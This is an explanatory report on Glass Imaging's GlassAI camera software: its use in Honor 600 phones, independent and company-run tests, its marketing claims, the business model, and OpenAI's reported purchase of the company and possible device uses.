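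Another check, which needs no reference, is to blur the finished picture with the camera's measured PSF, apply the colour mosaic and compare the result with the RAW data. Differences larger than the noise would reveal an error. Passing wouldn't prove the picture right, because the blur would also hide invented details of the kind the lens removes.

Photographing the same still scene ten times with a phone on a tripod would catch some of the remaining errors. The noise would change with each shot, so strands of hair that moved or disappeared between pictures would probably come from noise. A trained network can also make the same mistake every time, so testers should then turn the target by a few degrees and repeat the series. Real threads in a cloth would turn with it, but a weave invented by the network might stay aligned with the rows of pixels.

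## Which products used GlassAI, and how did it do on real devices?

The only confirmed product with GlassAI is the Honor 600 series, a pair of phones that the Chinese manufacturer launched in April 2026. Glass Imaging also demonstrated its software on iPhones, a Motorola, a Xiaomi and a drone, but none of their manufacturers has announced a device that uses GlassAI.

The first product took longer than the founders expected. Attar told PetaPixel in 2023 that the software would be in some phone models in 2024. When the host of CXOTalk asked in the 2025 interview which phone had the best camera, Bishop praised the hardware of some Chinese phones and added, "wait till we're shipping". No second customer has become public since. Rao told PetaPixel in 2026 that the team was working on many devices but could not discuss unannounced ones, and Glass Imaging named no buyer when it said its RAW video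 system was ready for production.

### Which Honor phones use it?

Both phones have a 200-megapixel main camera and a 12-megapixel ultra-wide camera, according to Honor's (2026) launch announcement. Only the Honor 600 Pro has a telephoto camera, with 50 megapixels and a 3.5x lens. The Pro also has a faster chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite, while the standard 600 has a Snapdragon 7 Gen 4.

PetaPixel describes GlassAI only in the standard 600, where it processes zoomed photos from the main camera in place of a telephoto lens. Attar said the technology was in the "600 series", which would include the Pro. That is plausible, because the Pro also has to crop the main camera's image to zoom in by less than 3.5x and could use the same network for those photos. Its telephoto camera would need its own network.

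The standard model's chip is surprising because Glass Imaging had given its live phone demonstrations on Qualcomm's flagship chips, which have much faster NPUs than mid-range ones. On a chip with 20 TOPS, for example, the network in the company's 2026 study would need at least 1.1 seconds to process a 12.5-megapixel photo. The Honor 600 may therefore run a smaller network or finish processing photos in the background.

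### What happens at 4x zoom

At normal zoom, the Honor 600 merges blocks of 16 pixels, each 0.56 µm wide, into single pixels 2.24 µm wide, which gives a 12.5-megapixel photo. When the owner zooms in, the phone crops the frame and has fewer pixels to add up:

| Zoom | Share of sensor used | Sensor pixels | Sensor pixels per pixel of a 12.5-megapixel photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | All | 200 million | 16 |
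| 2x | 1/4 | 50 million | 4 |
| 4x | 1/16 | 12.5 million | 1 |
| 10x | 1/100 | 2 million | 0.16 |
| 30x | 1/900 | 0.2 million | 0.02 |

tbreak's *Honor 600 Review* calls the 4x crop "lossless" and gives 30x as the maximum. "Lossless" is accurate in one sense, because at 4x the sensor still has a pixel for every pixel in the photo. But the crop comes from a patch of sensor only about 2.3 by 1.7 mm, and each pixel receives a sixteenth of the light that a merged one does. If a merged pixel collects 16,000 photons, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 126. A single pixel then collects 1,000, and its ratio is about 32. The crop also keeps the Hex Bayer pattern, which makes demosaicing harder.

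The Honor 600 is an easier case for diffraction and noise than the cameras in the company's study, because its lens has a lower f-number. Amateur Photographer lists the Pro's main camera at F/1.9, and Honor describes the same 200-megapixel camera for both phones. At F/1.9, the diffraction spot in green light is about 2.6 µm across, or 4.6 pixels. The F/2.6 telephoto cameras discussed earlier have spots of about six pixels, and each of their pixels gets only about half as much light.

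Above 4x, the phone has to create pixels as well as restore them, which would need GlassAI's burst-based zoom, Honor's own enlargement software, or both. PetaPixel quotes a description of GlassAI improving photos "across the zoom range", but neither Glass Imaging nor Honor has published which zoom levels the network covers.

### What Honor credits

Honor's launch announcement doesn't mention Glass Imaging. It credits the camera's quality to Honor's own AiMAGE system, which includes AI Super Zoom 2.0, AI Cloud Enhancement and E2E AI Remosaic. Honor says E2E AI Remosaic makes the camera 24% more sensitive to light.

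GlassAI is designed to make remosaicing, the conversion to an ordinary Bayer pattern, unnecessary. Honor may use the name for GlassAI, since phone makers often sell a supplier's technology under their own brand. The name may instead refer to a separate program that runs when GlassAI doesn't. The announcement is consistent with both readings, so the evidence that the phone contains GlassAI comes from Glass Imaging and PetaPixel's article, not from Honor's description of the camera.

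Honor appears to handle colour itself. Its product page for the Honor 600 advertises a "proprietary AI Color Engine" that uses several cameras to judge the lighting. This fits the Glass Imaging founders' plan to restore detail and let each phone maker choose its own colours.

### What reviewers found

Reviewers liked the standard Honor 600's main camera. TechRadar found its pictures impressively crisp and its use of AI subtle compared with the phone's generative editing tools. ITPro's *The Honor 600 is a superb budget smartphone* (2026) praised the detail in night shots.

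Reviewers were less satisfied with the zoom. Expert Reviews listed the lack of a telephoto camera as a drawback, and Yanko Design's *HONOR 600 Review* said people with a serious interest in zoom photography would notice its absence most. These criticisms are partly judgements of the specification, and a reviewer may mark the phone down for lacking a telephoto camera whatever its photos look like. Even so, they are a commercial problem for software meant to replace a telephoto lens.

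Reviews of the Honor 600 Pro give some idea of what a real telephoto lens adds. Notebookcheck found its photos clean at 7x and noticeably worse above 10x. The pixel count explains much of this. At 7x, the Pro uses a quarter of its 50-megapixel telephoto sensor, which leaves 12.5 million pixels, as many as the standard 600 has at 4x. At 10x, it has about 6 million. Gizmochina compared the Pro with Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra at 10x and saw heavy smudging and visible artefacts around edges in the Pro's picture. It also found oversharpening and smudged black plastic in some pictures from the Pro's main camera.

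GlassAI is supposed to prevent those faults, but it isn't clear from the reviews which software caused them. A photo from either phone may pass through several of Honor's programs. OCWorkbench reports that AI Super Zoom 2.0 uses cloud-based algorithms on the Pro from 10x to 120x, so Gizmochina's 10x picture may have been processed in a data centre. Honor also advertises an Image Engine with one AI model for RAW data on the phone and others in the cloud for telephoto shots, detail, texture and colour. The praise is also hard to attribute, because the detail in a sharp picture from the standard 600 might come from GlassAI, Honor's software or a large sensor in good light.

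Comparing photos from the Honor 600 Pro and the older 400 Pro would help show how much GlassAI contributes. Amateur Photographer reports that Honor kept the previous camera setup and refined the imaging pipeline, so differences between the two phones' photos should come mainly from software and processing power. Those differences would still reflect all of Honor's changes, not only GlassAI. Isolating its effect would require processing the same RAW frames with and without it, and no one has published such a test for the Honor 600.

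### DXOMARK's test

The strongest independent result comes from DXOMARK, a company that tests and ranks phone cameras. Glass Imaging sent it the software to try on a Motorola Edge 40 Pro, according to PetaPixel's *Google Ventures Backs Company Making Smartphones as Good as ‘Real’ Cameras*. GlassAI raised the phone's telephoto score by 50 points, which the article describes as an almost twofold improvement, so the score must have risen from a little over 50 to a little over 100. This put the Motorola among the 15 best phones in DXOMARK's database for telephoto quality, ahead of the iPhone 15 Pro Max.

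To test zoom, DXOMARK's engineers ordinarily take more than 400 pictures, some in the lab and others of natural scenes outdoors, indoors and in low light. They compare the natural scenes by eye with a reference, and use software to measure charts photographed in the lab at 20 to 1,000 lux. A program that only exaggerated edges would probably lose points for artefacts. Frédéric Guichard, who runs DXOMARK, said GlassAI had significantly improved telephoto quality and reduced noise indoors and outdoors.

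However, the Motorola had more room to improve than a phone with good zoom would have had. When DXOMARK tested the unmodified phone, it named zoom as the area with the most potential for improvement. The telephoto camera had 12 megapixels and only a 2x lens, equivalent to 50 mm on a full-frame camera. Quality dropped noticeably at 70 mm, and DXOMARK called the pictures "pretty much unusable" at 100 mm and beyond.

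The Motorola's lead over the iPhone 15 Pro Max is harder to explain, because the iPhone has a 5x telephoto camera, equivalent to 120 mm. To match that view, the Motorola has to crop its 12 megapixels to about 2, roughly a sixth of what the iPhone has. But DXOMARK's telephoto score covers focal lengths from about 40 to 300 mm. Between 50 and 120 mm, the Motorola can use its telephoto lens while the iPhone has to crop its main camera, so much of the Motorola's lead may come from that range. Separate scores for each focal length would show whether it does, but the published announcement gives only the total.

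Glass Imaging chose to submit the software and announced the result together with a funding round. Whether it paid for the test is not public. The result is still more convincing than the company's own sample pictures, because an outside team at DXOMARK took the photos and applied a standard procedure. The test shows that GlassAI can greatly improve a weak telephoto camera, but a doubled score doesn't mean the photos have twice as much detail.

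### The company's own comparisons

Glass Imaging ran the remaining demonstrations itself. Their value depends mostly on whether both pictures came from the same camera, since otherwise a better lens or sensor could explain the difference:

| Device | Year | Who ran it | Compared with | Same camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro Max, 5x | 2023 | Glass Imaging | Apple's processing | Yes |
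| Motorola Edge 40 Pro | 2024 | DXOMARK | The unmodified phone | Yes |
| DJI drone | 2024 | Glass Imaging, with PetaPixel watching | The drone's own picture | Yes |
| Qualcomm reference phone | 2024 | Glass Imaging | iPhone 16 Pro Max | No |
| iPhone 16 Pro Max, 5x | 2025 | Glass Imaging | Apple's processing | Yes |
| iPhone 16 Pro Max, 15x | 2026 | Glass Imaging | iPhone 16 Pro Max and 17 Pro Max | Only the first |
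| Xiaomi Mix 4 selfie camera | 2026 | Glass Imaging | The unmodified phone | Yes |

The iPhones are the hardest test of the software, because Apple's processing is already good. In 2023 Glass Imaging argued that the iPhone 15 Pro Max's new 5x lens captured more detail than Apple's software extracted. Its sample pictures, which PetaPixel published, showed finer texture and stronger colour in small details. Attar said the files were also smaller, because noise is hard to compress. PetaPixel called the improvements dramatic, but the company had chosen the scenes, and PetaPixel didn't take its own photos for the article.

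Aggarwal's 2026 slides show the same subject at 15x zoom from an iPhone 16 Pro Max, with and without GlassAI, and from the newer iPhone 17 Pro Max. At 15x, the older phone crops its 12-megapixel telephoto picture to a ninth, or 1.3 million pixels. The newer phone has a 48-megapixel telephoto camera with a 4x lens, so its crop keeps about 3.4 million. The company evidently wanted to show that GlassAI could match or beat the newer phone. If it did, the software made up for having well under half as many pixels. The slides include no measurements. One gives the ISO setting as 100, but others have "XXX" in place of the number, so viewers can't tell how dark the scenes were.

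The drone picture is stronger evidence, because PetaPixel's staff were there when the company took it. The DJI drone's own version had mushy detail and poor highlights and shadows. PetaPixel thought the version Glass Imaging processed from the RAW file looked as if it came from a camera with a much larger sensor. The demonstration showed that the method works on cameras outside phones, but not that a drone could run the network in flight, because the company processed the file afterwards.

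The Xiaomi Mix 4, released in 2021, has an under-screen selfie camera, a type that Attar called "just horrible". Aggarwal's slides show several selfies with and without GlassAI, again without ISO values or scores. Like the Motorola's camera, the Mix 4's was easy to improve on. So was the camera of an unnamed Android phone that the founders showed on CXOTalk, whose lens put coloured fringes and double edges on a distant building. GlassAI's most striking improvements came from cameras with obvious faults. This fits its design, because a network trained to reverse a lens's errors has more to correct when the errors are large. The improvement on a good flagship phone is likely to be smaller.

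### What did "10x" mean?

In May 2025, Glass Imaging said GlassAI would "boost camera performance 10x" but didn't say what it had measured (its press release appears in Image Sensors World's *Glass Imaging raises $20mn* (2025)). Optics and Photonics News repeated the number as the startup's claim. PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging Raises $20 Million Funding Round to Expand AI Imaging Tech* (2025) instead described "significantly sharper" images.

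The 10x figure predates GlassAI. When the company was promoting its anamorphic camera, Attar said that sensors collecting around nine times more light, together with AI, would raise image quality "up 10x", according to Digital Trends' *New A.I. system could upgrade smartphone cameras*. Engineers can at least measure that increase in light. GlassAI doesn't add any light to a single exposure on an existing phone, so the earlier explanation can't support the later claim.

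The company's results give very different multiples, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Improvement |
|---|---|
| DXOMARK telephoto score, Motorola | Almost 2 times |
| LPIPS in the simulated study, 0.35 µm | About 2 times lower |
| MTF50 in the simulated study, one direction | 2.5 to 3 times |
| MTF50, horizontal times vertical | 7.5 to 9 times |

The last row comes closest to ten, because a picture that resolves three times as many lines both across and down can hold nine times as many points of detail. But those results rely on simulated cameras and a weak traditional ISP, and the company published the study a year after the press release. "10x" is best read as a slogan. The measured gains of two to three times are large for a software change, and they are a more accurate guide to what a phone's owner might notice.

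### Selling software instead of glass

Glass Imaging offered its software library to manufacturers, not to photographers. In 2023 it said it would consider an iPhone app, but not soon.

Attar told CXOTalk that phone makers once hoped to cut the price of a camera from about $5 to $1, but costs rose as they added more cameras, stabilisers and high-resolution sensors. The cameras in a flagship phone can now cost $50 to $100 in total. He estimated that matching GlassAI's improvement in quality with better lenses and sensors would cost several tens of dollars, and the parts might not fit in the phone, while the software cost about a tenth as much.

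That suggests a few dollars per phone. If the software cost $4 and the equivalent hardware $40, a manufacturer selling five million phones would pay $20 million instead of $200 million. Attar wouldn't discuss the company's actual prices. The comparison depends on his estimate of how much hardware the software can replace, and it leaves out the cost of a fast NPU, though most phones already have one for other purposes.

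The Honor 600 is a sensible phone to try this on because mid-range phones often lack a telephoto camera to save money, and its 200-megapixel sensor gives the software enough pixels for a moderate zoom. Expert Reviews says a component shortage had raised the phone's launch price, which gives the manufacturer more reason to leave parts out. Folding phones also have reason to use this approach, because each half is so thin that Attar estimates a camera has only a half or a third of the usual space.

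Software could also let manufacturers use worse lenses on purpose. Attar said this made sense only if it brought a benefit, such as a lower price, a thinner phone or room for a larger sensor. Bishop noted that flagship Android phones had grown to 14 to 16 mm thick at the camera and barely fitted in a pocket. No known product uses GlassAI this way, and the Honor 600 pairs it with a large sensor and a fairly bright lens.

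The largest phone makers were the hardest customers to win. Asked why Apple didn't build the same thing, Bishop said big companies had thousands of people and years of investment in conventional ISPs. They can also afford to develop a neural ISP themselves, as Samsung's researchers have begun to do, whereas smaller manufacturers have more reason to buy one.

Qualcomm was important to the business because its chips, according to Bishop, are in most Android phones. Once Glass Imaging had adapted its software to those chips, it could offer the same basic system to many manufacturers. Both Honor 600 models use Qualcomm chips. Qualcomm also let Glass Imaging demonstrate its technology at Qualcomm events, including the demonstration in Hawaii that PetaPixel reported. Apple and Google design their own chips, so selling to either would have required a separate version, though Glass Imaging had already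 run demonstrations on iPhones.

In 2025, one reader of Image Sensors World doubted that software like GlassAI could reach real products before someone solved its power consumption and delay. Within a year, GlassAI was in the Honor 600. Neither Glass Imaging nor Honor has published how much energy a GlassAI photo uses on that phone.

### Markets beyond phones

Rao told PetaPixel that wearables, drones, cars and medical devices could benefit from GlassAI, and Aggarwal's slides add virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, security cameras and cinema. Glass Imaging has shown results from a drone, but it hasn't named a customer in any of these markets.

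The same network would not suit all these uses equally. A drone can save RAW files for processing after it lands, so speed hardly matters for still photos. Smart glasses, which Bishop called an up-and-coming trend, have tiny cameras that badly need the correction but little battery power to run it. A car has more power, but its cameras have to deliver every frame on time. In medicine, a false detail could change a diagnosis, so a company would need much stronger evidence than attractive sample pictures.

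Another obstacle for large cameras is their processors, which Bishop said lag behind those in phones because manufacturers sell far fewer cameras. If camera makers adopted chips like Qualcomm's, Glass Imaging could offer them versions of its software too. The cameras' larger pixels and better lenses would leave the software less to correct, except in dim light or with an old lens. PetaPixel planned to give the company old lenses with glaring flaws to see whether GlassAI could remove the flaws without losing the character that photographers like.

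## What did OpenAI buy, and what could it use it for?

OpenAI quietly bought Glass Imaging in the months before September 2026, according to a 14 September Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Other outlets' accounts are based on that story, so they don't independently confirm the sale. Only some of the Journal's sources gave the valuation of more than $300 million, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI buys smartphone camera startup Glass Imaging*, so the price is less well supported than the purchase. OpenAI did not immediately answer TechCrunch's request for comment, Constantin reports, and neither company is known to have confirmed the sale since.

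No published account gives the terms of the purchase, so OpenAI may not have paid the full valuation in cash. Buyers of startups often pay partly in shares, or hold back some of the money until key staff have stayed for a few years.

### The price and the money raised

Glass Imaging raised money three times before the sale:

| Round | Date | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | By 2022 | $2.2 million | LDV Capital |
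| Extended seed | 2024 | $9.3 million | GV, Alphabet's venture fund |
| Series A | May 2025 | $20 million | Insight Partners |

PetaPixel reports that Future Ventures and Abstract Ventures jointly led the 2024 round. The three amounts add up to $31.5 million, or $29.3 million if the extended seed round included the first one. Either total fits the roughly $30 million TechCrunch reported. OpenAI therefore paid about ten times what investors had put in.

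The 2025 round valued the company at about $100 million. If that figure included the new $20 million, the investors in that round bought a fifth of the company, a share worth $60 million at the sale price. If it didn't, they bought a sixth, worth $50 million. Unless special terms changed their payout, they made two and a half to three times their money in little more than a year. Insight's managing director Praveen Akkiraju had also joined the board.

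Between the two valuations, Glass Imaging finished its RAW video system and put GlassAI in a commercially available phone. But a buyer that badly wants a team may pay more than the business would otherwise be worth. Because Glass Imaging's revenue is not public, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in valuation came from sales and how much from OpenAI's need for camera engineers.

GV's involvement is a little awkward because its owner, Alphabet, also owns Google, which makes Pixel phones and competes with OpenAI in AI. When GV backed Glass Imaging again in 2025, GV partner Erik Nordlander praised the company's "commitment to interoperability", meaning its willingness to work with many manufacturers' cameras. A new owner with its own devices has less reason to keep that commitment.

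### The staff and the customers

OpenAI presumably acquired Glass Imaging's network designs, automated lab, patents and customer contracts, along with any employees who agreed to stay. Neither company has said whether Attar, Bishop and their colleagues now work at OpenAI, or whether Honor can keep using the software.

GlassAI should keep working on Honor's existing phones because it runs on the phone's own chip and doesn't need a server that OpenAI could switch off. But each new camera needs its own network, and only Glass Imaging is known to produce these networks. If OpenAI stopped serving outside customers, Honor could keep selling the 600 series but would need another supplier for its successor. The unannounced devices the company was working on in June would then also need another supplier.

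### Which devices does OpenAI plan?

OpenAI entered the hardware business in May 2025, when it paid $6.5 billion in stock for io Products, a startup founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. That was more than twenty times the reported price of Glass Imaging. OpenAI then hired dozens of Apple employees, according to Riley. It has also reportedly invested in Opal, which makes webcams.

OpenAI's first device is likely to have a camera. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing The Information, described a speaker that uses its camera to learn about its owner and surroundings. It also mentioned a smart lamp, and glasses that OpenAI was only considering. In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker has no screen, runs on a battery and has parts that move on their own (Constantin, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*,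 2026). *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) adds that OpenAI planned to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though the dates could change. By August, reports described the speaker as a doughnut the size of a hockey puck, priced at $300 to $400 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device*, 2026).

All of this comes from leaks, and none of it mentions Glass Imaging. A Korean news story, *오픈AI, 카메라 기술 품었다⋯자체 AI 기기 개발 박차* (정, 2026), reports that OpenAI has not disclosed which product will use the technology and describes a camera in new hardware only as a possibility.

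If OpenAI does intend to use the technology, GlassAI could go into a speaker due in 2027, but Glass Imaging's unusual lenses would probably have to go into a later product. The speaker's lens and sensor were probably chosen before the sale, but Glass Imaging says it can fit a network to an existing camera in one or two weeks.

Glasses look less likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025, "I don't like smart glasses," and told the journalist Alex Heath in September 2026, "I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light." Pero (2026), in *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a 'No' for OpenAI*, points out that the newer remark falls short of a flat "never", and that some smart glasses have no camera. If OpenAI does stay out, weak demand won't be the reason. The parent company of Ray-Ban, Meta's partner, said it sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses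 last year, according to a Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：不喜欢智能眼镜 和戴着摄像机的人交谈很不舒服* (2026).

In the same interview Altman said that some devices belong on a desk, some in a pocket and some on the body, and that OpenAI would take its time releasing them. TechRadar's opinion piece *‘I find it very uncomfortable’* treats his remarks on glasses as a possible clue to Ive's design. This is speculation based on a weak clue, because Altman's objection to a camera on the face of the person opposite doesn't rule out one on a table or clipped to a jacket. The reported speaker would also point a camera at people in their homes.

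Apple's lawsuit adds some uncertainty to all these plans. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, accusing them of a coordinated scheme to take confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into hardware (Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). OpenAI replied that Apple was shifting the blame for its own security failings, according to 정. In mid-October OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes (2026), *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). The judge called an injunction for Apple "highly likely" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)).

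Law360's summary of the complaint doesn't mention Glass Imaging. The startup was already years old when OpenAI moved into hardware, and its own papers and public demonstrations document its software. That history may make the technology easier to defend in court than work by engineers who came straight from Apple, though nobody has reported this as a motive for the purchase.

### Does a restored picture help a model?

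A speaker without a screen could send pictures to a phone, but its camera would probably mainly supply images to a model. Glass Imaging developed GlassAI for human viewers, and a picture that looks better to a person is not always more useful to a model.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a printed letter is an O or a C. Call the sharp versions x₁ and x₂. The camera blurs the letter, which the matrix K represents, and adds noise of strength σ to each pixel. The best possible reader blurs both candidates in the same way and picks the one closer to the recording. How often it is wrong depends on one number:

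d = ‖K(x₁ − x₂)‖ / σ

This is the difference between the two blurred letters, measured in units of noise. For ordinary random noise, with both letters equally likely, the chance of an error is the area under a bell curve beyond d/2. Take a case where d would be 10 with a perfect lens, and let the real lens keep 30% of the contrast in the gap that separates a C from an O:

| Recording | d | Chance of an error |
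|---|---|---|
| Perfect lens, one frame | 10 | 3 in 10 million |
| Real lens, one frame | 3 | 7% |
| Real lens, one frame, sharpened | 3 | 7% |
| Real lens, ten frames merged | 9.5 | 1 in a million |

Sharpening doesn't help this reader, as the data processing inequality implies. Merging frames helps a great deal, because it adds light.

Unlike the ideal reader, a real model does not have K, the camera's exact blur. A model trained on millions of ordinary, processed photos from the internet may fail to read letters in RAW data from a tiny lens with coloured fringes and a Hex Bayer mosaic, even when the data contains enough information to read them. GlassAI could account for the camera's characteristics and turn the RAW data into the kind of picture the model was trained on. This would help less if OpenAI trained a model on the device's own RAW data.

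Experiments on object recognition support the same conclusion. Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017), in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, removed stages of a conventional ISP and measured the effect on eight vision programs. Only demosaicing and the tone curve mattered much. They proposed a camera with a separate mode for machine vision, which would switch off the ISP, take coarser readings from the sensor and save about 75% of the energy, with a small loss of accuracy. GlassAI performs demosaicing but usually leaves the tone curve to the phone maker, so OpenAI would have to add one.

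More recent work trains vision models directly on RAW data. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2025) introduced 7,785 RAW images taken in nine kinds of light and weather, with labels on more than 135,000 objects. Models first trained on finished photos did not make full use of the RAW data, but training on RAW images from the start was harder because of the noise. The researchers therefore used a model trained on finished photos to guide the new one, which detected objects better in difficult conditions without any extra image processing beforehand. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses a small network to adjust the RAW image for an existing vision model instead of a human viewer. It improved detection by day and night with less computation than larger learned ISPs.

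These results suggest that a vision model doesn't need beautiful pictures. Côté and colleagues found that lenses optimised for detecting objects could improve detection while making the image look much worse. But a car or a chair is relatively easy to detect in a poor image, because most of the evidence is in large shapes. None of these experiments tested GlassAI or showed how much restoration helps with small print.

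### When fine detail matters

Many image models shrink a large photo before they process it, because the computation grows with the number of pixels. Shrinking hides most of what GlassAI corrects. Take the five-pixel blur from the edge measurement described earlier, and shrink a photo from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000:

| Pattern repeats every | Contrast left by the lens | In the shrunken photo |
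|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 98% | Every 8 pixels |
| 16 pixels | 93% | Every 4 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 75% | Every 2 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 30% | Too fine to record |

Any detail coarse enough to remain after the image is shrunk had already kept at least three quarters of its contrast. Each new pixel also averages 16 old ones, which cuts random noise to a quarter. A model that only has to detect whether someone has entered the room would therefore gain little from GlassAI in good light.

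GlassAI might make a real difference when the model examines part of the photo at full resolution, for example to read a medicine label held up to a speaker. A capital letter in 12-point type is about 3 mm tall. Through a lens with the field of view of a phone's main camera, it is about ten pixels tall at a distance of 1 metre. That is enough to tell most letters apart if the strokes are clear, but a five-pixel blur would run the strokes together. In the shrunken photo the same letter is two or three pixels tall, which is too small to read. At 3 metres the letter is only three pixels tall even in the full photo, and any software that produced a clear letter from one frame would mostly be guessing.

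Guessed detail could do more harm in an image that a model has to read than in a holiday photo. A person who sees a smudged dose on a label may look again, but if the restoration network has turned the smudge into a crisp, wrong digit, the model has no sign of the error unless the network also outputs an uncertainty estimate. GlassAI tends to leave doubtful areas soft, which is useful because the next program can at least detect from the blur that detail is missing.

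Owning both the restoration network and the model would let OpenAI train them together. Training could minimise:

L = L_picture + λ × L_task

L_picture is the error in the restored image, L_task measures mistakes in reading or recognition, and λ sets their relative importance. With λ at zero, the network restores pictures for people. With a large λ, it keeps whatever helps the model, even if the picture looks odd. A device that both takes photos and answers questions about them might need two versions of the network. OpenAI hasn't announced any such work, but ordinary phone makers would find this use the hardest to copy because few have a leading vision model.

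### What a small device would gain

Per-camera correction becomes more useful as the device gets smaller. A speaker the size of a hockey puck would be about 25 mm thick, three times as thick as a typical phone, so it may have room for a decent lens, but a device worn on a collar would not. If the collar device's lens and sensor were half as wide as a phone's, at the same F-number, its camera would collect a quarter of the light and its signal-to-noise ratio would halve. Merging four frames could make up for that when nothing moves. Correcting for the lens would also let designers use cheaper optics with more aberration, which matters in a product that costs $300.

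Battery life is the main obstacle. The network in Li and colleagues' study needs about 1.8 trillion operations per megapixel. Assume a chip that performs five trillion operations for each joule of energy, and a small battery that holds one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules:

| Task | Energy | What the battery allows |
|---|---|---|
| One 12.5-megapixel photo | 4.5 J | 800 photos |
| One 1-megapixel frame every second | 0.36 J per second | Under 3 hours |
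| One 0.25-megapixel crop | 0.09 J | 40,000 crops |

These figures leave nothing for the sensor, the radio or the rest of the device, so a wearable could not run this network on every image it captures. It could instead capture small, low-resolution images continuously and restore a crop only when someone asks about a label or a sign.

Sending the RAW data to a data centre would move the computation off the device, but there would still be a delay. A 12.5-megapixel frame at 10 bits per pixel is about 16 megabytes, which takes six seconds to upload at 20 megabits per second. The upload would also give OpenAI a detailed picture of someone's home, whereas a crop restored on the device could reveal much less.

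Training a separate network for every camera would be less of a burden for OpenAI than for a supplier to many phone makers. A company that makes two or three devices in large numbers, each with one camera model, needs only two or three networks.
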